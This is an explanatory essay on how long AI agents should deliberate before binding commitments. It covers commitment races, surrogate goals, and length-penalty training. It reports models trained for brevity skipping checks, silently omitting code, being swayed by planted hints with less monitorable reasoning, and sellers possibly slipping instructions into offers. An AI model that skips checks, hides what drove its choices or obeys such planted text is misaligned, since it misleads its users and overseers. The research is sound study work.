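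The extra value comes partly from a third move, in which the second player concedes. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second player would never do it without the agreement. Under the agreement, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays 3 in return, which produces the 5 and 3 in the table. If both write "dare", they draw lots. They crash with a probability of five in twelve and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

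A driver who has already thrown out the steering wheel cannot make this agreement, because it might require swerving. The agreement is itself a binding commitment, so the order of commitments matters. Someone who made it a rule never to commit early could also miss the improvement.

DiGiovanni gives another example in which the order matters. An AI that wants to protect people could build a successor with a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what really matters. The successor might want to keep a worthless file from being deleted, and concede slightly more to save the file than to save people. Anyone making threats would then do better to threaten the file, and nobody would get hurt if they carried out the threat.

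A surrogate goal arguably works only if the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that knows threats will target a file it considers worthless has less reason to keep its demands modest, and its counterparts may refuse to cooperate if they expect higher demands. A successor that already has the surrogate goal when it sets its demands cares about threats to the file, so it has a reason for restraint that the original AI would lack if it set the demands first.

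Developers can cause the same problem with a sensible-sounding rule. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the AI would have no one to ask and could not adopt a surrogate goal. The company could have avoided this by letting the AI adopt one without approval when it cannot reach any humans.

An AI capable of waging such a war may be clever enough to find these improvements itself, and DiGiovanni agrees that AIs will probably use them by default. But DiGiovanni thinks that earlier and less capable systems, or the people in charge of them, could rule them out first. It is also unclear when each side would want to take part, because the existing proofs assume, among other things, that agents choose their commitments independently, which they don't in a commitment race. If a counterpart's agreement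 is harder to win once that counterpart has moved first, an AI could also lose the chance of an improvement by committing too late.

### Do current models stop to think?

The agenda includes plans for a direct test of deliberation. Researchers would give a model a high-stakes decision, a clear reason to find out about mechanisms such as simulated conflict, and enough time and tools to do so. The model would fail if it committed without investigating them. DiGiovanni wants to start with simple conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and later to more realistic simulated environments. Failure would show that the model was hasty even without time pressure, but only on one specialised subject, so the test would not show whether the same model reads a delivery clause before it accepts an order.

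No results from this test were known by early December 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on a related question, whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. A model could make such a commitment after long thought, so this willingness is a separate problem from deciding too quickly. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how to run tests of this kind and which behaviour counts as unambiguously bad.

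For now, the agenda offers only an informal observation that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. If so, giving them longer to think might not be enough. In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, published in November, DiGiovanni (2026) lists weak reasoning about these improvements and a lack of attention from leading AI companies among the factors that make lock-out more likely.

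Researchers have begun to test the improvements themselves. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tried several ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, and reports that no earlier experiments in the area were known. To check for side effects, it asked the models whether they agreed with statements from an existing dataset, and the surrogate goals changed the answers very little or not at all. This suggests that developers could add a surrogate goal without disturbing a model's other views, but not that an agent in a hurry would think of adopting one.

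### From the argument to a deliberation floor

None of these researchers proposes a minimum amount of deliberation, so the case for one is an inference from their work. An agent that decides for itself how long to think will stop when it expects to gain nothing more, so it won't look for a flaw it has never conceived of. A person or company that has watched thousands of similar deals may know that such flaws turn up in, say, 3% of them, and could reasonably require a check that the agent would have skipped.

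The inference is stronger for some kinds of deliberation than for others. Waiting helps if new information is coming, as with the customer who will decide within a week. Checking helps if someone already knows what tends to go wrong and can tell the agent where to look. Requiring 2,000 more thinking tokens helps only if the agent would use them to think of something new, and the research on unawareness gives no reason to be confident that it would.

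The closest measure in the agenda to a floor on deliberation is a voluntary checklist. DiGiovanni hopes to collect scenarios in which an early decision rules out a later improvement, and to turn them into a short list of warning signs that AIs and their overseers could consult before they commit. DiGiovanni adds that the plan may fail if most of the danger comes from commitment races generally, which a checklist would do little to stop.

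The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns in its agenda that, even if it is good for AIs to avoid locking out safe Pareto improvements, attempts to make them do so could have large and harmful side effects. This is one reason it focuses on narrow, unmistakable failures of reasoning and does not try to change models' general bargaining behaviour. A compulsory pause before every binding commitment would be a much broader intervention. In the worked example, an agent required to pause would lose 0.44 on every deal with a 2% chance of a flaw. The pause could also delay a commitment that would have made a safe Pareto improvement possible.

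## The view that waiting can cost more than haste

In the earlier example, a factory did better by waiting a week to hear whether its customer would renew a contract. But if the factory had wanted to insure against losing that customer, it would have had to do so before the answer came. Delay can do more harm than haste because some agreements are possible only while the facts are unknown, and because a rival can exploit an agent that is known to be waiting. Some protective commitments may also work only if an agent makes them before any others. None of the researchers who make these arguments was writing about deliberation floors, so applying their work to one is an inference, and how well it applies depends heavily on whether the wait lasts seconds or years.

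### Deals that need uncertainty

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good deals will no longer be available after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would improve extremely quickly. The essay responds to the common view that society should put off lasting agreements until after that period, when it will know more and have had time to reflect.

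Its simplest example has two agents and two equally likely futures. In one future, A has 100 units of resources and B has 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Both agents dislike risk, and each values its resources at the square root of the amount, so 100 units are worth 10 and 25 units are worth 5. Without a deal, each has an expected value of 7.5. If they agree to split everything equally, each gets 62.5 units in either future, which is worth about 7.91.

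Now suppose they wait until they know which future they are in. If A has the 100 units, sharing would lower its value from 10 to 7.91, so it refuses the deal that both agents wanted before they learned the facts.

The deal also has to be binding, because whoever ends up with 100 units must hand over 37.5 of them and would by then rather keep them. If either agent could cancel after learning the facts, the agreement would protect neither of them.

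Forethought is most interested in a deal between the United States and China. In its model, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other is left with 1. Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so at even odds the gamble is worth no more to it than a guaranteed 100 units. Guaranteeing both sides that much takes only 200 units, and the other 9,800 are the gain from a deal. If *p* is the chance that the United States would win, the gain is:

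gain = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| Chance that the United States would win | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 8.8% |

Waiting for news reduces the average gain from a deal, even if the news might bring the odds closer together. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance, and a deal now would gain 84.1% of all resources. News will soon move that chance to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. A deal would then gain 93.5% if the chance fell to 70% and 60.2% if it rose to 90%, an average of 76.8%. Forethought shows that, whatever the starting odds, the expected gain never rises with time if both sides agree on the odds and update them rationally.

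According to the essay, a deal between great powers needs some way to survive the moment when one of them realises that it could take everything. They might keep their strength in balance as they grow, but that would work only if each could observe the other, no single betrayal could be decisive, and both cared enough about the future. Private parties could put their current wealth in escrow, but courts often won't enforce a contract over income from an arrangement that doesn't exist yet.

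Forethought also takes seriously the objection that people would sign deals before they were wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold them for trivial sums. The essay therefore suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, and capping what anyone can stake at, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The parties could also agree to void the deal if a future AI model found that it had been poorly conceived given what they could have known at the time, but not simply because one of them had lost the bet.

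A better reply may be to commit to less. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) is the author's summary of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Owen Cotton-Barratt responded there that the parties could agree now on just the general principles of exchange and leave wiser people or AIs to work out the terms later. A commenter on the LessWrong copy goes further and suggests that some agents could do all their thinking first and then pay out as if they had been insured. In the first example, A would learn that it had 100 units and still hand over 37.5, because it would have agreed to do so before it knew. An agent that judges only by consequences would generally keep the units, though, and the commenter accepts that not all agents may be capable of this in time.

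Forethought's argument is much stronger against a wait of years than against one of seconds. The essay compares its deals to a farmer's sale of wheat before the harvest to lock in the price. If the farmer's agent thinks for 20 seconds before signing, the harvest is still months away and the buyer is still interested, but waiting until after the harvest would make the deal pointless.

Even a short wait can be too long if the facts are about to come out, such as an official price due in ten seconds. Thinking can also settle the question. Forethought imagines two mathematicians whose work depends on opposite answers to an unsolved problem, and who agree that whoever is right will pay the other. If both their AI agents could solve the problem while deliberating, there would be nothing left to bet on. If only one agent could solve it, the other should be wary of any bet that agent still offered.

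### When a rival knows that an agent must wait

A short wait matters more if the other side can use it to commit first. Suppose two agents, A and B, play Chicken with the following payoffs, A's listed first.

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −10, −10 | 5, 0 |
| **A swerves** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

With no deliberation floor, either agent can commit before it learns what the other has done. If B dares with probability *q*, daring is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* to A, and swerving is worth 3(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 1/6. If both agents dare with that probability, they crash one time in 36 and each averages a payoff of 2.5.

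Suppose A can't commit to anything for 20 seconds, and B knows it. B immediately makes a binding commitment to dare and shows A the commitment. When the 20 seconds are up, A can swerve and get 0 or dare and get −10, so it swerves and B gets 5. Thinking better during the wait wouldn't help A, because 0 is the most it can get once B has committed. If B hadn't known about the wait, it would have had no special reason to hurry.

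If neither agent may commit for 20 seconds, B can't exploit A in this way. But waiting alone doesn't get them to 3 each, because an agent that expects the other to swerve still gets 5 by daring instead of 3 by swerving. Unless something else changes during the wait, they will play the same game 20 seconds later and average 2.5 again.

To reach 3 each, they have to use the time to agree that both will swerve. This requires four assumptions:

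- The floor covers every way of committing, including locked instructions to a subagent, and each agent can verify that the other is bound by it.
- Neither agent can commit to daring between the end of the floor and the start of the agreement.
- The agents can communicate while they wait, and each can bind itself to swerve on condition that the other does the same.
- Each agent prefers a certain 3 to what it expects without an agreement.

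The last assumption fails if one agent is much faster. Suppose that, without an agreement, the agents race to commit when the floor ends, and the loser always sees the winner's commitment and swerves. An agent that expects to win more than 60% of these races will average more than 3, so it won't agree to an even outcome. If A would win 70% of the time, it would average 3.5 and B would average 1.5. They could still both gain if they agreed to swerve and B gave A 0.75, leaving A with 3.75 and B with 2.25.

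| Arrangement | A's average | B's average | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, balanced case | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 36 |
| Floor on A only, visible to B | 0 | 5 | None |
| Floor on both, no agreement, balanced case | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 36 |
| Floor on both, binding agreement to swerve | 3 | 3 | None |

*The Commitment Races problem* describes this pull towards early commitment. A company that set a minimum amount of deliberation for its own agent would be at a disadvantage unless its competitors did the same, which is a reason to prefer rules that make everyone wait.

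Customers may not choose the more careful agent either. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) argue that the assistants that serve their users best will be "those that commit the fastest and the hardest". They imagine two people, Rita and Robert, who prefer different restaurants, job candidates or suppliers. If Rita's assistant commits first, Robert has fewer options left and Rita is more likely to get her way. This argument comes from game theory, and they do not test it on real assistants.

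They also point out that committing first can hurt Rita, because Robert may feel coerced and gradually come to trust her less. With the payoffs above, committing first earns Rita 5 instead of 3, but losing one later deal worth 3 would more than cancel the extra 2. This is a good reason for restraint between colleagues or regular trading partners, but a weaker one for an agent that buys from a different stranger each time. Gabriel and colleagues add that Rita and Robert may both fail to realise that the assistant is to blame, in which case Rita would have no reason to change how it behaves.

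An agent subject to a floor can also protect itself by committing to a rule in advance. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes agents that make partial commitments early, such as never accepting less than half, and decide the rest after they have thought or learned more. These commitments can depend on what the other side does, so an agent doesn't have to give in to whoever moves first.

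In the game of Chicken, A's developer could publish a rule before A starts work. Under the rule, A will swerve if B commits to swerving, but will dare one time in seven if B commits to daring. B would then average about 2.86 from daring, slightly less than the 3 it would get from swerving. The rule can therefore give each agent 3 even though only A has to wait. The developer can take as long as it likes over the rule, because no counterpart is waiting yet.

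The rule works only if B sees it before committing and believes it. If B dares anyway, A averages −1.43, which is worse than the 0 it would get by always giving way. The developer also needs to know the payoffs fairly well. If daring successfully were worth 8 to B instead of 5, A would have to dare in return more than a quarter of the time to deter B.

DiGiovanni also suggests that an agent could defend itself by not receiving information about the other's commitments until it can make its own. If B knows that A can't hear it, B gains nothing by announcing early that it will dare. A would then return to the balanced game, where it averages 2.5 instead of 0. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because the other agent might do the same, and two agents that can't hear each other can still crash.

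This argument depends on whether the other side can commit, and make its commitment known, before the wait ends. It applies even to a minimum wait of a few seconds, because software can commit and send proof in far less time. A longer minimum gives slower rivals the same opportunity.

It does not apply to every purchase, however. If a shop sells pumps at a posted price of $90 and never negotiates, it can't use the agent's 20 seconds to get a better deal, though the agent still risks losing the pumps if they sell out. A floor on one side is most dangerous when the terms are still open and each party could force the other to accept worse ones.

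### Protective commitments that may have to come first

The main candidate is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what an agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls the extra goal a "honeypot".

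According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, surrogate goals arguably have to come first because protection can make an agent greedier. For instance, a protected agent might demand 60% of a resource when it would otherwise have demanded only 50%. DiGiovanni cites Oesterheld for this order of commitments.

If this is right, a rule that delayed surrogate goals but not demands could do real damage. The forum version of the agenda, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, similarly warns that efforts to stop AIs from ruling out safe Pareto improvements might delay some supporting commitments for too long.

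But Oesterheld's point is about the order of commitments, not their speed. If an agent has to wait 20 seconds before adopting a surrogate goal and another 20 before making a demand, it still adopts the surrogate goal first. A short mandatory wait would change the order only if it didn't apply to demands, or if the agent could avoid it by having a subagent make the demands. The developer could also give the agent its surrogate goal before deploying it, so that adopting the goal wouldn't delay any negotiation.

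The order is much harder to protect over years. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who will hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. If they know that the AI will use surrogate goals, they may make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train it. A floor on the AI's own commitments would not prevent this, and a long one would leave time for more such decisions. DiGiovanni adds that a conflict might also break out before the protection is in place.

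There is a case for taking time over the surrogate goal itself, because an agent that adopts one in a hurry is more likely to misjudge which threats appeal to its opponent. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive different threats are to the one making them. Suppose an agent assumes that threatening a worthless file will seem as useful to an opponent as threatening the agent's factory. If the opponent finds the factory a slightly better target, it will go on threatening the factory and the surrogate goal will achieve nothing.

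How much will depend on surrogate goals is also uncertain. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study another form of protection, in which agents submit programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate. They prove that, under mild conditions on what the agents believe, each agent always prefers to use renegotiation. The agenda makes surrogate goals a priority for early adoption only if the assumptions behind results like this prove doubtful and surrogate goals do not need them. In that case, a floor lasting years would need an exemption for surrogate goals, but one lasting seconds could treat them like any other commitment, as long as agents adopted them first.

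## What training for shorter reasoning changes

How well an agent uses even a few seconds of thinking time depends partly on its training. Developers who want to reduce overthinking often train models to reach answers in fewer tokens. They hope to remove only wasted reasoning, but an agent about to sign a contract may need some of the reasoning that this removes, such as rechecking a clause that is usually fine. The evidence, nearly all from small models trained on mathematics problems, suggests that mild pressure to be brief removes mostly waste, while strong pressure also removes reasoning the model needed.

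### How a length penalty works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. If only correctness counts, a right answer earns the same reward with 50 tokens as with 2,000, an example from *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026). Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a reward that falls as a correct answer gets longer:

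R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The value z is the length of the answer minus the average length of the correct answers to the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps z to a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 for an answer of average length and higher for a longer one.

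Suppose a model gets a problem right three times, using 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. The average is 3,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000. With α at 0.4, the rewards are:

| Answer | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | −1 | 0.269 | 0.892 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| Wrong, any length | – | – | 0 |

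A correct answer of any length scores above 0.6, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. Training then compares each answer with the others to the same problem. The short answer scores about 0.14 more than the average of the other two, and the long one about 0.14 less, so the model learns to produce more answers like the short one.

Now suppose the 4,000-token answer was the 3,000-token answer plus 1,000 tokens spent checking a special case that turned out to be fine. The check did not change the answer, so it only lowered the reward, from 0.800 to 0.708. Because the program grades only the final answer, a sensible precaution lowers the reward as much as padding of the same length. Training therefore rewards the model for dropping any step that did not change a graded answer.

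A check that catches enough mistakes can still raise the average reward. If the model would be right 50% of the time without the check and 60% with it, the average rises from 0.40 to 0.42. But on problems that the model usually gets right, this reward discourages even a check that catches every mistake. A model that is already right 90% of the time would average 0.72 without the check and at most 0.708 with it.

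The pressure to shorten answers also continues after they get shorter. The average length falls with them, so a 2,000-token answer that was once short becomes typical, and the model has to write even shorter answers to get the same reward.

Even a small α can put strong pressure on a model to shorten its answers, because many training methods divide the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If α were 0.04 instead of 0.4, the three correct answers would earn almost equal rewards of 0.989, 0.980 and 0.971, but after the division their scores would be +1, 0 and −1 with either α. Arora and Zanette found that the division shortened answers so quickly that accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out.

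### How much of the lost reasoning is waste?

Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several values of α and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems, listed here from easiest to hardest.

| Version | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626 tokens, 92.6% | 4,044 tokens, 93.3% | 13,173 tokens, 55.7% |
| α = 0 | 1,346 tokens, 93.6% | 3,340 tokens, 92.7% | 11,725 tokens, 53.7% |
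| α = 0.1 | 813 tokens, 91.7% | 2,824 tokens, 92.1% | 10,893 tokens, 51.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 249 tokens, 88.9% | 1,978 tokens, 88.3% | 9,209 tokens, 53.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 106 tokens, 82.3% | 1,719 tokens, 83.3% | 9,832 tokens, 51.3% |

With α at 0.1, the model used 30% fewer tokens on MATH-500 than before training and lost about one percentage point of accuracy, so most of what it dropped there was waste. With α at 0.4, it used 106 tokens on a grade-school problem, compared with 1,346 after the same training without a penalty, and accuracy was 11 points lower. The biggest cuts came on the easiest problems, as the reward would lead one to expect. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so small differences in that column mean little.)

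Arora and Zanette suggest that at 0.4 the answers shortened too fast for the model to adapt. If so, better training might avoid much of the damage. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) similarly blame lost accuracy on poor optimisation. They report that training with a very simple penalty cut output by more than 70% and gave higher accuracy than all the earlier methods they compared.

One of Arora and Zanette's examples shows what the shorter reasoning leaves out. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model reasoned for more than a page, imagining apples and blocks and considering whether the sum might mean something different in binary or Boolean algebra. After training with α at 0.4, it reasoned for three sentences. The longer reasoning was unnecessary for this sum, but a purchasing agent does sometimes need to consider whether a term could mean something else, such as whether "delivery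 in May" means the goods leave the seller in May or reach the buyer in May.

### Gentler penalties

Several methods published in 2026 apply the pressure more selectively. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) penalises only answers that exceed a target length, strengthening the penalty when the average answer is above the target and relaxing it when the average is below. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 62.7% fewer tokens on mathematics competitions and gained 0.8 points of accuracy. A stronger 4-billion-parameter model lost 1 point of accuracy when its answers shrank by 26%, and 5.5 points when they shrank by 38%.

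In *Shorten After You’re Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply no length penalty until accuracy is improving steadily, and then penalise only correct answers that are much longer than the shortest correct one. This shortened answers to mathematics problems by 33% without hurting performance. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) concentrates the penalty on the steps that seem to contribute least.

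These refinements protect accuracy, but they do not protect precautions that happened to make no difference. A check that confirms what the model already believed could easily look unimportant. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a penalty designed to reduce self-verification deemed redundant. The training used only mathematics, but the effect carried over to science questions, programming and other tasks. A model that learned to check less in mathematics might therefore also check less before making a purchase.

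### Fewer second thoughts and coarser methods

One sign of checking is backtracking, when a model stops and reconsiders an earlier step. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, a model's average number of backtracks per MATH-500 answer fell from 19.14 to 6.39. A 2026 study from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, quotes these figures and points out that a shorter answer has less room for backtracking anyway.

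The MATS researchers therefore trained Qwen3-4B with the same kind of reward and counted how often it wrote "wait" per token. This rate also fell during training, so the model backtracked less even relative to the length of its answers. The longest correct answers contained more backtracking per token than the shortest, which explains why a reward for brevity discouraged it. But on multiple-choice questions where the model followed a misleading hint, it backtracked at about the same rate with or without the penalty.

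The study's spelling test shows a more worrying change. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors there were. Before training, the model recited the text and checked each word, and it was right 94% of the time. After training with α at 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, it had gone through the text a paragraph at a time and found no errors.

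The model chose this coarser method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty seems to have affected its plan as well as its wording. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it went back to checking every word, so it could still use the careful method but no longer chose it as reliably.

This result is small, based on one text and about 100 attempts per model, and the researchers put the gap at roughly 2.3 standard deviations. They compared the penalised model with the original rather than with one trained the same way but without the penalty, so the training itself may explain some of the drop. The penalised model maintained its accuracy on competition mathematics, so a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed the change. An agent that read a contract one section at a time could similarly overlook an altered figure.

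In another test, the researchers asked for a small change to a piece of code and told the model to return the complete result. On two of the tasks, a more heavily penalised version often made the change but stopped early, leaving out later parts that needed no editing. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part did need editing, performance recovered fully. A second model that read the reasoning found no sign of a decision to leave anything out. A programmer might easily restore the missing code, but omitting the unchanged clauses from a contract could change its terms.

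The researchers also compared responses to 100 ordinary user requests and found little difference in made-up facts, confusion or tone. Overall, they concluded that the penalty had no critically bad side effects, though they tested only small models.

### Does the reasoning still show what drove the answer?

Someone reviewing an agent's purchase may want to know why the agent accepted the terms. Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They often test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as a Stanford professor's opinion. If the model switches to the professor's answer, its reasoning should mention the hint.

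Arora and Zanette found that length penalties made reasoning less faithful, whereas the MATS researchers found that the penalties made it more faithful. The results differ mainly because the studies defined "faithful" differently. Arora and Zanette counted any mention of the hint as faithful, and checked for mentions by searching the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The MATS researchers had a language model judge whether the reasoning presented the hint as a basis for the answer. If a model wrote that the professor favoured A but that it had to think for itself, and then chose A, its reasoning was faithful by the first definition and unfaithful by the second.

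Both trends can be true of the same models, because a penalised model can mention the hint less often but give it as a reason more often. Suppose the original and penalised models each follow the hint 100 times. The original mentions the professor 60 times and gives the professor's opinion as a reason in 20 of those cases. The penalised model mentions the professor 45 times and gives the opinion as a reason in 35.

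The MATS researchers checked this explanation by applying both definitions to Arora and Zanette's models. Faithfulness rose with the penalty under the stricter definition. When they searched for mentions of the hint instead, they reproduced the earlier results within the margin of error for all but one model, though they had to try different positions for the hint, which also affected the rates. The stricter definition is more useful to someone reviewing a purchase, because an agent can mention a seller's claim in its reasoning without saying that the claim decided the purchase.

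Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a third definition in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asking whether reading a model's reasoning about one case helped other models predict its answer to a similar case. They trained three models with three kinds of length pressure, some at several settings, and this measure fell significantly in 11 of the 15 resulting versions. It fell mainly because the trained models had become less consistent, so even perfect explanations would have been a poorer guide to their answers.

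For example, one model originally predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range. When asked the same questions repeatedly, it gave its most common answer 99.4% of the time. After length training, that share fell to 83.5%, although the model still presented glucose as the main factor in its reasoning. An agent with this problem might accept a contract on one attempt and refuse it on the next, giving similar reasons each time.

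Some of the trained models were also easier to mislead. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a sentence to medical questions that presented a wrong answer as the one doctors choose most often. The added sentence raised one model's chance of giving that answer by 25 percentage points before training and 39 afterwards. A seller could try something similar by telling an agent that most buyers accept a certain clause.

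Under moderate pressure, another model could usually still detect from the reasoning that such a sentence had influenced the answer, but this became much harder under the heaviest pressure. In one model, the share of misled answers whose reasoning made no apparent use of the sentence rose from 6% to 40%. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that made reasoning both shorter and, on safety tests, easier to monitor.

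### From mathematics to contracts

As of early December 2026, no known study compares how agents trained with and without a length penalty handle real negotiations or actions they cannot undo. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to test models on long tasks with tools, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete them reliably enough.

The nearest experiment, *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In Hanabi, each successfully played card earned 1 point, and a very short response earned up to 0.5 more. A version trained on all three games improved by 22.9% on a harder form of Hanabi that it had not practised, so a reward for brevity need not stop a model from learning to reason about another player. However, the players do not negotiate, and a bad game has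 no consequences beyond that game.

When researchers train models to bargain, the details of the reward affect how readily the models commit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that one stage of reinforcement learning made models too inclined to close deals. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reduced the share of games in which an agent conceded too much, from 17.3% to 13.6%. A length penalty could make models more inclined to close deals, since accepting an offer also ends the need to think about it, but this is a guess.

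Outside mathematics, it is also harder to tell whether a short answer is efficient or careless. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a model that predicts what a user will search for. A brief response may mean that the user's intention was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular search without looking at the user's history. Under continued pressure to shorten its reasoning, the model eventually stopped reasoning altogether, and its predictions got worse. A purchasing agent that always picked the most popular pump could likewise look efficient on most orders.

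The concern about binding commitments is therefore an inference from how these rewards work. In mathematics, failing to consider an alternative does no harm if the answer is right. But a contract can look right when the agent signs it and turn out months later to contain a flaw that the agent never looked for. Even when the flaw is found, a reward like Arora and Zanette's gives 0 to ruinous and trivial mistakes alike.

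Suppose 95% of an agent's contracts are sound without a final check, and the check would catch every flaw. With the earlier rewards of 0.800 without the check and 0.708 with it, the agent averages 0.76 if it skips the check and 0.708 if it runs it, so training discourages checking. If each flawed contract also carried a 10-point penalty, skipping the check would average only 0.26, and training would encourage checking. A developer could therefore keep the length penalty and still teach an agent to check its commitments, as long as the training included some that go wrong and penalised them heavily.

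## How thinking budgets and defaults are set in deployed agents

Training shapes how much a model tends to think, but the companies that run it can turn its thinking up or down. They often choose one setting to suit a product's ordinary requests, and that setting also applies when the agent agrees to a contract. Some of the strongest models now default to high effort, but as of early December 2026 no known setting on them guarantees any thinking before a particular action. How much an agent thinks before making a binding commitment therefore depends on the judgement of the model and of whoever chooses its settings.

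### Budgets, effort settings and adaptive thinking

The developer of a model, such as Google or Anthropic, decides which thinking controls exist and what their defaults are. An operator, the company that builds a shopping or negotiating agent on the model, can send a setting with each request. The person using the agent can change the setting only if the product allows it. Google's Gemini app lets users choose low, medium or high thinking, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026).

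According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, operators can give Gemini 2.5 Pro a fixed thinking budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens. If they set none, the model decides how much to think, up to 8,192 tokens. A budget sets a maximum but no minimum, so the model could stop after 50 tokens even with a budget of 32,768.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects everything the model produces, including its use of tools, so an agent on a low setting also looks fewer things up. Anthropic warns that on long agent tasks its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort. A purchasing agent might, for example, skip the search that would have found the seller's returns policy.

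Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* recommends letting the model decide how much to think when work mixes trivial and complex requests. A high effort setting still makes the model think more often and more deeply.

| Control | What it does | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking budget | Caps the thinking tokens for one response | Operator |
| Effort setting | Makes the model more or less inclined to think and use tools | Operator, or the user if the product allows it |
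| Adaptive thinking | Varies the thinking from turn to turn | Model |
| Output limit | Caps thinking and answer together | Operator |

If Claude Fable 5.2 reaches its output limit while still thinking, the response ends without an answer. An agent that hits the limit on its final turn would therefore fail to reply, which could lose the deal but would not commit the user to a bad one.

Operators can also use a written instruction to ask for less thinking. Claude Fable 5.1 usually obeys an instruction to answer without deliberating. In tests described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2 still thought despite such an instruction when effort was set to medium or above. This change could also help protect a buyer's agent from being rushed into a commitment, since a seller might put a similar instruction in an offer.

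### Settings in December 2026

Fable 5.2 has five effort levels, from low to max, and defaults to high. It always uses adaptive thinking and rejects fixed budgets. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set reasoning effort to "none", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists levels from low to max for the preceding model. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen defaults to high and rejects both token budgets and the "minimal" level that some earlier Gemini models accept, according to the trade site Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026).

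| Model | Default effort | Can the operator switch thinking off? | Known guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unconfirmed | No | None |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | High | No known way | None |

Even when operators cannot switch off a model's thinking, they cannot require the model to think on every request. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that in adaptive mode a model can skip thinking when a request is simple. The nearest thing to a minimum has been a model with only one effort level. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* notes that gpt-5-pro, an older OpenAI model, accepts only high effort. Even that setting does not fix the number of tokens, since OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the company's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level.

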